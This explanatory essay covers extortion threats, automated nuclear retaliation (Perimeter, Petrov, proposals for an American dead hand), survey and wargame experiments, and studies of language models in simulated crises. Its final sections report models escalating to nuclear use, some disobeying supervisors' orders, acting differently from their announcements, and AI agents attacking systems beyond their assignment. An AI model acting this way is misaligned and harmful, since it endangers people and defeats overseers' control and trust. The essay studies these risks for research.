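Carrying out an extortion threat can harm the threatener much less than mutual destruction would. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500. She demands $1,000. If she has bound herself to press the button when he refuses, she gains on average from the threat as long as the probability that he refuses is below two-thirds. For the doomsday machine, that probability had to be below one in 101.

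Alice can threaten only Bob's own interests if he is selfish, but if he cares about strangers, she can threaten them instead. With advanced technology, she might even threaten to create large numbers of digital minds and make them suffer. If their suffering means nothing to her, she loses only the computing power by carrying out the threat. She could also always threaten to create more suffering, whereas a threat of destruction can't go further than killing everyone.

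Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far, and argues that such an outcome would be worse than extinction. Extortion could lead to such an outcome. Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, argues in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future* that after superintelligence arrives, some groups might bind themselves to produce things that others consider terrible unless they are given more resources. If they carried out some of these threats, the future could be worse than nothing.

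One objection is that Alice, like other threateners, needs a commitment device, and Bob has no reason to help her prove that it works. This obstacle is serious today but would be weaker for AI systems that could rewrite themselves and show others the result.

Bob could also adopt a known policy of ignoring threats. Altruists may find this especially hard because others would suffer if they refused, and a threatener might doubt that they would keep to the policy. Surrogate goals are an attempt to avoid the choice between giving in and letting others suffer, by drawing threats towards something harmless.

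Other powerful groups would have good reason to outlaw such threats, since they could be the next targets. Forethought warns that preventing threats might be quite hard. Would-be extortionists may gain more from trade than from threats, but Forethought thinks mutually beneficial trades are much less likely between groups that always want more resources, no matter how much they have.

Some people would also deny that any amount of suffering could make the future worse than extinction, particularly if that future contained much happiness too. Nobody has shown that digital minds can suffer. If they can't, a threatener would have to harm living creatures, which would make it much harder to cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

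## Automated retaliation and autonomous agents in practice

Nobody has built Kahn's doomsday machine, but the Soviet Union designed, and may have deployed, a system to launch its missiles if its leaders were killed. Work on Perimeter, which Russian commanders called the Dead Hand, began in the 1970s. Soviet planners feared that a surprise American strike would kill the leadership, or cut it off, before anyone could order retaliation. Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from interviews with former Soviet officials and engineers, who disagree about whether it could launch without human help.

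### How Perimeter worked

An early account came from a former American launch officer who had interviewed some of the people who designed and operated the system. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes how it started and how its orders reached the missiles. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, explain what happened in between. Put together, the two accounts give five steps:

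1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, sends a coded message to a radio bunker south of Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles. Until it arrives, the bunker can't issue a valid launch order.
2. Sensors watch for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect an explosion, the system checks for a link to the General Staff and waits between 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt.
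4. If no order comes, launch authority passes to the duty officers in the bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which fly over the country for about half an hour and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The crews at the missile sites don't have to do anything.

Blair describes a rehearsal on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated the radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at a test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

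Requiring several conditions at once makes an accidental launch less likely, but the reduction is smaller if one event could satisfy more than one of them. Suppose that in a crisis the sensors have a 1 per cent chance of reporting an attack that isn't happening, the link to the General Staff has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the officers would wrongly launch half the time if both happened. If the two faults are independent, the system launches by mistake in one crisis out of 20,000. But a single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could set off the sensors and cut the link. If the link fails in half the cases where the sensors wrongly report an attack, the system launches by mistake in one crisis out of 400.

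### Conflicting witnesses

Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was fully automated. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

In a December 1992 interview, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described a system already in place that would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said that it was not switched on and that the military would activate it only in a crisis.

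Two other witnesses denied that this automatic trigger ever entered service. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes General Andrian Danilevich as saying that the Soviets had explored such systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger and that his superiors had approved it, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had said that the system was in place.

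The witnesses may have been talking about different things. Burr and Savranskaya distinguish the command rockets, which people could launch by hand, from an automatic trigger that would launch them on a signal from the sensors. The Soviet Union may have deployed the rockets and the bunker but rejected the trigger. That would fit the 1984 rehearsal, which showed that a launch order could travel from the bunker to a missile, but not that the sensors could start the process. It would not fit Korobushin's claim that nobody needed to push a button. Horowitz and colleagues can't tell from the interviews how automatic the deployed system was, and experts still disagreed in 2026. The interviewers worked partly from notes, and the witnesses were recalling events from years before.

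If people did make the final decision, nobody knows what they would have done. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quotes David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Dead Hand, calling the bunker officers a "so-called human firewall". Some of the people Hoffman cites think officers drilled to obey would have launched the rockets without hesitation, while others think they would have stopped to deliberate. The officers would have known only that nuclear explosions had occurred and that their superiors weren't answering.

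Keeping the system off in peacetime is a safeguard only if officials agree on what counts as a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who joined Korobushin's interview, said his department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. Neither man said anyone activated the system in those years, but by that standard it could have stayed on for a long time.

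### A secret deterrent

Horowitz and colleagues offer an explanation for the Soviet silence that puzzled Leskelä. Relying on reports from former Soviet officers, they write that Perimeter was meant to influence the Soviet leaders themselves. An ambiguous warning of attack would put them under pressure to launch before they lost their missiles, but a machine that guaranteed retaliation would let them wait. Hoffman likewise told ABC News that the system was meant to give ageing leaders more time, not to deter the United States.

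By Korobushin's figures, Soviet leaders would have had less than 13 minutes after radar confirmed a missile attack to decide whether to launch their own missiles before the first one landed. Satellites would detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the military would not treat it as confirmed until radar tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Sending the order took 13 seconds and preparing the missiles about a minute. The leaders may not have been eager to launch. During an exercise in 1972, according to a general who was there, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

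Suppose a leader counts starting a nuclear war by mistake as a loss of 100, and failing to retaliate against a real attack as a loss of 50. Without a machine that can retaliate for him, he should launch on warning if he thinks the chance that the attack is real is above two-thirds. If he trusts a machine to retaliate nine times in ten, his expected loss from waiting during a real attack falls to 5, and he should launch only if he is more than 95 per cent sure. This works even if the enemy doesn't know about the machine, as long as the leader trusts it. But the machine might also launch by accident, and that risk could cancel the benefit.

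This makes Perimeter weaker evidence that states want commitment devices. It was a way to retaliate after a nuclear attack, not to extract concessions, and its apparent purpose was to keep leaders from launching too early rather than to bind them to a position in a dispute with the United States. It does show that a government was willing to consider automatic retaliation when it feared losing its leaders. Horowitz and colleagues also point out that the secrecy may lead an adversary to misjudge the risks a country is running.

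### Petrov's false alarm

In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, was responsible for alerting the leadership. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike", and the system's confidence rating was "highest". Petrov later said that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors.

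The satellites had detected flashes, which the warning system displayed as launches. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that people would have been less likely to overtrust the system if it had reported only a "flash". But the officer would then have needed time to work out what the flash meant.

Petrov could also draw on what he knew about the world. This matters because the chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was to begin with. Suppose that in calm times the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000, and that a system which never misses an attack gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. An alarm then has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 100 per night, the same alarm has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. An automated system would need an accurate estimate of the chance of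 an attack that night, and there are no past attacks on which to base one.

A device that operates only in crises would be running when alarms look most believable. RAND describes three scenarios for an inadvertent nuclear launch, one of which is the Dead Hand mistakenly indicating an attack. It adds that leaders may be more inclined to launch when tensions are high.

Petrov was probably not the last safeguard. In Korobushin's account, radar still had to confirm a satellite warning, and the radars would have found no missiles. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, two higher command posts would probably also have to confirm it, but a warning that showed enough missiles might bypass them and go automatically to the top of the chain of command. A larger false alarm could therefore have given an officer less chance to question it.

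### Delegating the decision to people

The United States had the same fear of losing its leaders, but it relied less on machines and more on its officers. Blair reports that American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He dates these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed they were still in force.

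These are almost the same conditions that Perimeter checked, so the same misleading evidence could fool both Perimeter and a commander. But a commander can try another telephone line, ask a colleague or simply wait, while an automatic trigger can do only what its designers thought of. Delegation, however, puts more people in a position to start a war. If ten commanders each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly launching in a crisis, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be almost 10 per cent.

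A government can also make retaliation more certain without software, by delegating the decision to commanders. Delegation is less rigid than a machine because a commander might refuse, but an enemy considering a first strike would be taking an enormous risk if it relied on every commander to refuse.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of American Patriot air defence batteries, unlike Petrov, trusted a machine that was wrong. They shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them British, and in both cases people had the final say over whether to fire. Army investigators blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement over one's own, and found that Patriot crews had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

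The crew that shot down the British plane had a minute to override the system and might have used it better with different training. Horowitz and colleagues report that Patriot operators now practise for such situations. The case suggests that keeping a person in charge of the final decision does little good if that person has no habit of questioning the machine. This matters for Perimeter's bunker officers, whose whole task was to act when nobody could give them orders.

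A mistaken shot by an air defence battery such as Patriot does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch would. But Patriot crews can rehearse against real aircraft, which appear on their screens in peacetime, while the crew of a nuclear retaliation system would have only simulated attacks to learn from.

No automated system has ever started a nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that such systems are safe. If Perimeter had been switched on in ten crises, with a 26 per cent chance of an accident in each, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no accidents. Outsiders don't know how many crises it has been switched on in, if any. Near misses are also hard to count, because governments have good reasons to hide them, and the details of Petrov's decision come largely from interviews he gave years later.

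### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) propose that the United States consider an automated system. They argue that new weapons are taking away the time a president needs to respond. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, while missiles take about 30 minutes when launched from land and about 15 when launched from submarines. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might not show up on radar until it was too late.

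Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They stress that this goes beyond Perimeter because the AI would assess the incoming threat itself. This also makes the proposal more dangerous. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, which are hard to produce by accident, while their system would have to act on the kind of warning that proved false in 1983.

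Lowther and McGiffin also weigh three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains, and decide on its response afterwards. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place fast missiles near its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI often fails and that it can't learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as it learned the board game Go. They say they are mainly concerned about the shrinking decision time, not which option the country chooses. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, describes their solution more bluntly as giving AI control of the launch button.

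In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the threat was exaggerated. Russia's Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres towards its target, is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance and so gives more warning. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can't reach an air base in Nebraska. For decades, submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington. Even if the capital were destroyed, some American missile submarines would be at sea and able to retaliate.

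The dispute depends mainly on whether enough submarines would survive any attack. If they would, the president can wait, and the remaining problem is getting an order to them. O'Brien suggests cheaper ways to do that, including mobile command posts, a presidential plane that can refuel in the air, and sealed orders for submarine captains to open if the government is gone. The case for automation is stronger if an enemy could find and destroy the submarines, but that would be a reason to protect them before building a machine to launch their missiles.

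O'Brien also doubts that an AI system would have accurate information about what was happening. An adversary would feed it false data before a war, and fighting would destroy many of its sensors and communication links. Unlike a Go program, which always has the position of every piece, a command system in a war may lack data on which of its own forces still exist.

He thinks AI would help more with analysis. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. If software had connected them sooner, leaders planning to bomb and invade Cuba might have learned that nuclear warheads were probably already there.

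### When automation steadies a crisis

Horowitz and colleagues take a position between these two. They think automation can make nuclear forces safer when it does predictable jobs, such as carrying messages through jamming or sorting large amounts of sensor data. It can reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. It is most dangerous in unfamiliar situations, where it tends to fail badly, and when its users don't understand how it works.

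After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Both could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds, which probably made their leaders more comfortable with the change. But a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would reportedly return to its wartime target automatically, so an accidental launch could still hit the United States.

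Governments that fear a disarming strike are the most inclined to take such risks, as Horowitz has also argued elsewhere. They may set their warning systems to avoid missing a real attack, even if that means more false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worried most about missing an attack, while American officials worried most about false alarms. The states most tempted to automate may therefore be those whose warning systems are least reliable.

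A country may also delegate or automate launch authority because a rival's progress in AI seems to make its submarines or mobile missiles easier to find, even if that fear is mistaken. Horowitz and colleagues think finding and destroying a whole fleet of missile submarines at once would be extremely hard. Faster conventional war could have a similar effect, because a government that expects to lose within hours has a reason to threaten nuclear use early.

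They recognize that a state might automate to bind itself, for example by announcing that an attack on its homeland defences would trigger nuclear escalation. But because software is hard to verify from outside, they compare such a state to a driver in Chicken who has torn out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window.

Lowther and McGiffin claim that after the United States learned about Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If true, this suggests that disclosing such a system may discourage the attack it was designed to survive, but they give no evidence that Perimeter was the reason for the change.

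### Military AI by late 2026

No nuclear-armed state has publicly announced that it has given an AI system authority to launch, and the United States and China have both said that people should keep control of that decision. Outsiders can't check whether any state has delegated that authority. Russia's Perimeter system may still be running. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, as saying that it works and has been improved.

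Most of the uses that governments disclose involve analysing information. The Pentagon's Project Maven began by using AI to analyse video from drones. Russia opened a centre in Moscow in 2014 that combines data for conventional and nuclear operations, and has invested in AI partly to analyse such data. China has invested heavily in AI that helps its forces recognize an attack and respond faster.

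A machine that controls no weapons can still give dangerous advice. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program, VRYAN, to track the balance of power and estimate when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted what the leaders already believed, so the program's results reinforced the leaders' fears of an American attack. Those fears peaked during a NATO exercise in 1983. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to trust the program's numbers.

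Poseidon would take more than a day and a half to reach New York from Russian waters, so the two sides could agree to stop fighting while it was still on its way. Russia could recall it only if it could receive messages, but a communication link would also give an enemy a way to interfere with it. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it can choose its own target, and accounts differ on whether it uses AI to evade defences.

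The newest evidence about AI agents comes from outside the military. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had broken into other organizations' real systems during security tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, an OpenAI model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment unprompted.

The tested agents were not weapons systems, and the tests don't measure how often a military agent would fail. But a bounded threat needs an agent that will strike only the named target, and only if the stated condition is met. If the agent may go beyond its instructions, its owner can't be sure the punishment will stay limited, and the target can't be sure that giving in will prevent it.

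## Experiments on how people respond to automated threats

There is no historical example of a government using an automated nuclear system to win a concession, so researchers have asked people to imagine one. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report three survey experiments, two on the British public and one on Members of Parliament. A 2025 version of the paper includes in its main text a comparison with vaguer threats, which is in the appendix of the journal article. The main findings are the same in both versions.

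### A Russian invasion of Estonia

The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding large parts of the east, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend, and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. The researchers wrote three versions of the warning:

- In the ambiguous version, Putin says that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack, but he doesn't mention nuclear weapons.
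- In the explicit version, he says that Russia will respond at once by launching at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries.
- In the automated version, he makes the same threat and adds that AI systems will launch the weapon by themselves if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the leader making the threat has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz had him threaten to use "at least one" nuclear weapon because people might not believe a threat of all-out nuclear war.

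Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should join strikes that crossed it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by accident even if NATO held back. The table shows how automating the threat changed their answers, compared with an explicit threat that left the decision to Putin.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
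|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | up 12.3 points | up | no clear change |
| Support for crossing it | down | no clear change | down about 9 points |
| Chance of accidental use if NATO holds back | up over 13 points | up | no clear change |

In the first study, everyone read the ambiguous version and then one of the other two. Naming nuclear weapons had a large effect by itself. The share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use one rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for the strikes fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation also increased strong opposition to the strikes, which was 20 per cent among people who read the automated version and 10.9 per cent among those who read that Putin would decide.

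The automated version in that study also said outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the second study because a real system might have an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the drop in support for the strikes was no longer statistically significant. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that automation raised belief in the threat by over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 people. This is probably the second study, in which case the softer wording didn't make the threat any less believable.

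The MPs read all three versions, with the last two in random order. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the ambiguous threat, 38.5 per cent after the explicit one and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Automation barely changed their estimates, but their support for the strikes fell by about nine points, equivalent to ten or eleven of the 117 MPs changing their minds.

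That result is fragile. The nine-point gap comes from dividing the answers into support and everything else. On the full seven-point scale, the average rose only from 2.8 to 3.0. If automation made no difference, a gap of at least nine points would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But the researchers tested three outcomes on the MPs, and only this one changed. With three independent outcomes and no real effects, at least one would produce a result this unlikely about 6 per cent of the time.

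### Backing down without believing

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest one explanation for why MPs might give way to an automated threat that they don't find more credible than a non-automated one. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a person who can't judge the odds chooses whatever avoids the worst outcome. This explanation assumes that the MPs dislike unknown odds in themselves, as many people do, because an MP who cared only about the average outcome would treat a shaky estimate of 39 per cent exactly like a firm one.

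Alternatively, MPs may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for yielding to an unprecedented machine than to a familiar kind of threat. This would help explain why the public didn't show the same pattern, since ordinary citizens have no voters to answer to. The experiments don't test either explanation, and both depend on the machine being new.

The answers about accidents make the results harder to interpret, because the risk of a mistake weakens a target's reason to comply. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by over 13 points if NATO held back. By the respondents' estimates, then, crossing the line added no more risk under automation than under Putin's control. The MPs' average estimates were similar. Crossing the line added 12.2 points of risk when Putin would decide (38.5 minus 26.3) and 10.9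 when the machine would (39.1 minus 28.2).

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of accidents could help the threatener by frightening the target into backing down. That makes sense if Russia would switch the machine off once the target backed down, but the threat includes no such promise. Respondents may have assumed it, or they may have reacted to a frightening machine without comparing the two risks. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that greater belief in the threat explains a little over a quarter of automation's effect on support for the strikes in the first study, so other reactions could explain much of the rest.

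### What the threat costs Russia

Explicit nuclear threats made the British public more hostile than the ambiguous warning did. They increased the sense of threat from Russia and support for much higher defence spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to strengthen this reaction, but found no significant difference. They think the explicit threat had already pushed most people's answers close to the limit.

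A leader who has already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat may therefore provoke little extra hostility by automating it. The timing also favours the threatener, because a concession in a crisis would come within days, while rearmament takes years. The danger that the machine will fire is the main deterrent to automating the threat.

### How far to trust the answers

In the scenario, intelligence agencies vouch that the machine is real and switched on, so the experiments don't address the problem of proving this. Schwartz and Horowitz think a partly convinced target might also back down, but they haven't tested this because they didn't vary how sure the agencies were.

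Survey respondents faced no consequences for their answers, and their percentages look too high to be careful forecasts. Even with Putin in control and NATO holding back, MPs put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by accident at 26.3 per cent. The figures probably measure alarm better than they measure what people would bet on.

Britain should also be harder to intimidate than most targets, because it has its own nuclear weapons, leads the NATO force in Estonia and has a treaty obligation to help. But Russia's history with Perimeter may make an automated threat more believable from Russia than from other countries. The experiments also leave open whether the threat counts as deterrence or compellence, since Putin wants both to stop NATO from acting and to make it abandon a promise it has already made.

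Reading several versions in a row could have shown the MPs what the researchers were looking for. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that, in earlier research, telling people the purpose of an experiment barely changed their answers. Other work found that questioning the same people repeatedly gave results similar to those from separate groups, with standard errors 20 to 58 per cent smaller. If the MPs wanted to appear consistent, that would have hidden differences between the versions.

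The public may not be a good guide to what leaders would do. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments, in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time, and by a similar amount almost 90 per cent of the time. But in their own experiments, automation changed the public's beliefs and not the MPs'. The MPs' answers may also be an imperfect guide, because most MPs aren't nuclear experts and each answered alone, whereas a government would debate its decision.

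### Wargames with teams of players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied group decisions in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included people from government, the military, industry and universities. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous round, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

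The researchers varied only the cyber threats to nuclear command and control. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons. Others learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them. The rest were in both situations or neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first round, and only 9 per cent did in the second, all of which had the cyber weapon. Among teams that had it and were not vulnerable themselves, 21 per cent used nuclear weapons. Teams that were vulnerable but lacked the cyber weapon never did, contrary to the common worry that a government afraid of losing control of its nuclear weapons will use them early. Many players on these teams said that the vulnerability had made them more cautious, and some doubted that their own weapons would still work.

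Vulnerability, however, led teams to give launch authority to lower-level commanders or propose automating the launch, so that they could still retaliate. Some wanted the enemy to know this. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to launch automatically if the enemy attacked with nuclear weapons or if "we lose the war". The second condition goes well beyond Perimeter because it would turn a conventional defeat into a nuclear war.

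These plans are better evidence of demand for commitment devices than Perimeter is, which the Soviet Union kept secret. Schneider and colleagues write that many vulnerable teams turned to delegation or automation, but they quote only a few plans. A player also risks nothing by writing a reckless sentence on a form.

One team in the first round ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command network, and planned to tell the enemy. Of the teams that had the cyber weapon and no vulnerability, 45 per cent attacked the enemy's command network in that round and 82 per cent did in the second. The teams never played against each other, so nobody knows whether the announcement would have deterred such attacks. If it hadn't, one of the most common moves in the game would have triggered a nuclear launch.

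The players also trusted their own cyber weapon more than they feared the enemy's, although the researchers had described both in almost the same words. In the second round, about 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway. The same kind of overconfidence made crashes so common in the earlier Chicken example.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one is likely to be. Such a weapon could work only against a highly centralized command network with few backups. Schneider (2026) argues that this centralization can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, and that complicated and entangled networks make accidents more likely. A single AI system with authority over every launch would be an extreme case of centralization and an obvious target.

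### Autonomy as a signal

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame about a conventional conflict in which players could change how much autonomy their weapons had. Players used these settings to signal resolve and commitment, and the speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. They used autonomy much as Schelling's theory of brinkmanship would suggest, since the risk of unintended escalation is supposed to be what makes such signals effective. This was one exploratory game, so it shows that such escalation is possible but not how often to expect it.

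The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. One possible reason is that a government would find it hard to ignore an attack that killed its soldiers but could accept the loss of a drone. Removing crews may therefore weaken a threat, although automation may also strengthen it in other ways.

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that matter in deterrence, particularly signals of de-escalation. This would be a serious fault in a commitment device. A target that had decided to give in might withdraw its aircraft in stages or keep some flying to protect the retreat, and a machine could mistake that for defiance.

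Knowing that a rival uses a lot of AI may not by itself change how people respond very much. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The British surveys were about something much more specific, a machine with its own authority to launch.

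In a more direct test, one team would make an automated threat and another would respond to it. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear decisions in general, and argues that governments should fund them while the games can still shape policy.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is a danger for operators of such a system. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore make an operator more likely to accept a false alarm.

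The British public, by contrast, thought an automated nuclear system more likely to cause an accident than one under Putin's control. These findings are compatible, because a person may fear machines in general and still defer to one that gives a definite answer on a screen. If so, a target could fear a device that its own operators would rarely question. But identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from confirming a nuclear launch, and Petrov's doubts in 1983 show that high stakes can make an operator more sceptical.

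MPs saw little difference in accident risk between the automated system and Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have assumed a government would test such a system thoroughly before using it, and conclude that leaders may be a little less reluctant to adopt one than some people think.

### Bearing on the case for concern

Of the six claims in the case for concern, these studies bear most directly on whether targets believe an automated threat. The public believed such threats, at least when intelligence agencies vouched for the machine, but the MPs found them no more credible than an ordinary nuclear threat. The wargames give some support to the claim that actors want such devices, although the teams that chose automation did so mostly to be sure of retaliating.

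The evidence that some targets would refuse anyway is stronger. In the first study, more than four in ten members of the public still supported the strikes after an explicit nuclear threat, whether or not a machine would carry it out. Such refusals are more dangerous if automation makes the threat more likely to be carried out. Suppose that a target refuses an ordinary nuclear threat 60 per cent of the time, and that a human leader would carry out the threat after 5 per cent of refusals. The chance of nuclear use is then 3 per cent. If automation cuts the refusal rate to 51 per cent, but the machine would carry out the threat after 90 per cent of refusals, the chance of nuclear use rises to about 46 per cent. To keep it at 3 per cent, automation would have to cut the refusal rate to about one in 30.

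The effect on what a government does could be larger or smaller than the nine-point fall in support among MPs, because a fall of that size would change the result of a close vote but not a lopsided one. But automation would make nuclear use less likely in this example only if it persuaded almost every target to give in, and none of the experiments found an effect close to that size.

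## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

A government facing a threat might ask a language model for advice, or the owner of a commitment device might use one to decide whether the target has complied. Most experiments so far cast the model as an adviser or a national leader. They are still relevant to the second use because they measure how readily models make threats, how they respond to threats, and whether they give the same answer when asked again.

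### The first wargames

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, make military and foreign policy decisions for invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated early on. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

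A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes in simulations, and better reasoning didn't prevent this. A model that ignores orders would be a poor adviser. It would be even less suitable for triggering a commitment device, since its owner couldn't count on it to hold fire after the target gave in.

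Language models' tendency to escalate may be easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple, non-technical steps that users could take and found that they greatly reduced escalation. This is good for people who use models for advice, but it also means that a rival can't infer much about a model's behaviour without knowing exactly how its owner has set it up.

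### A tournament of nuclear crises

The early studies mostly used short or simple games, which gave models little chance to build a reputation or learn from an opponent's reputation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used 21 longer games, totalling 329 turns, in which two models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

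In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced what it would do and what would make it go further, and privately chose an action that didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Once a model reached the nuclear options, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push its action one to three steps higher. Only that model was told about the accident.

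| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached full-scale nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched its announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |

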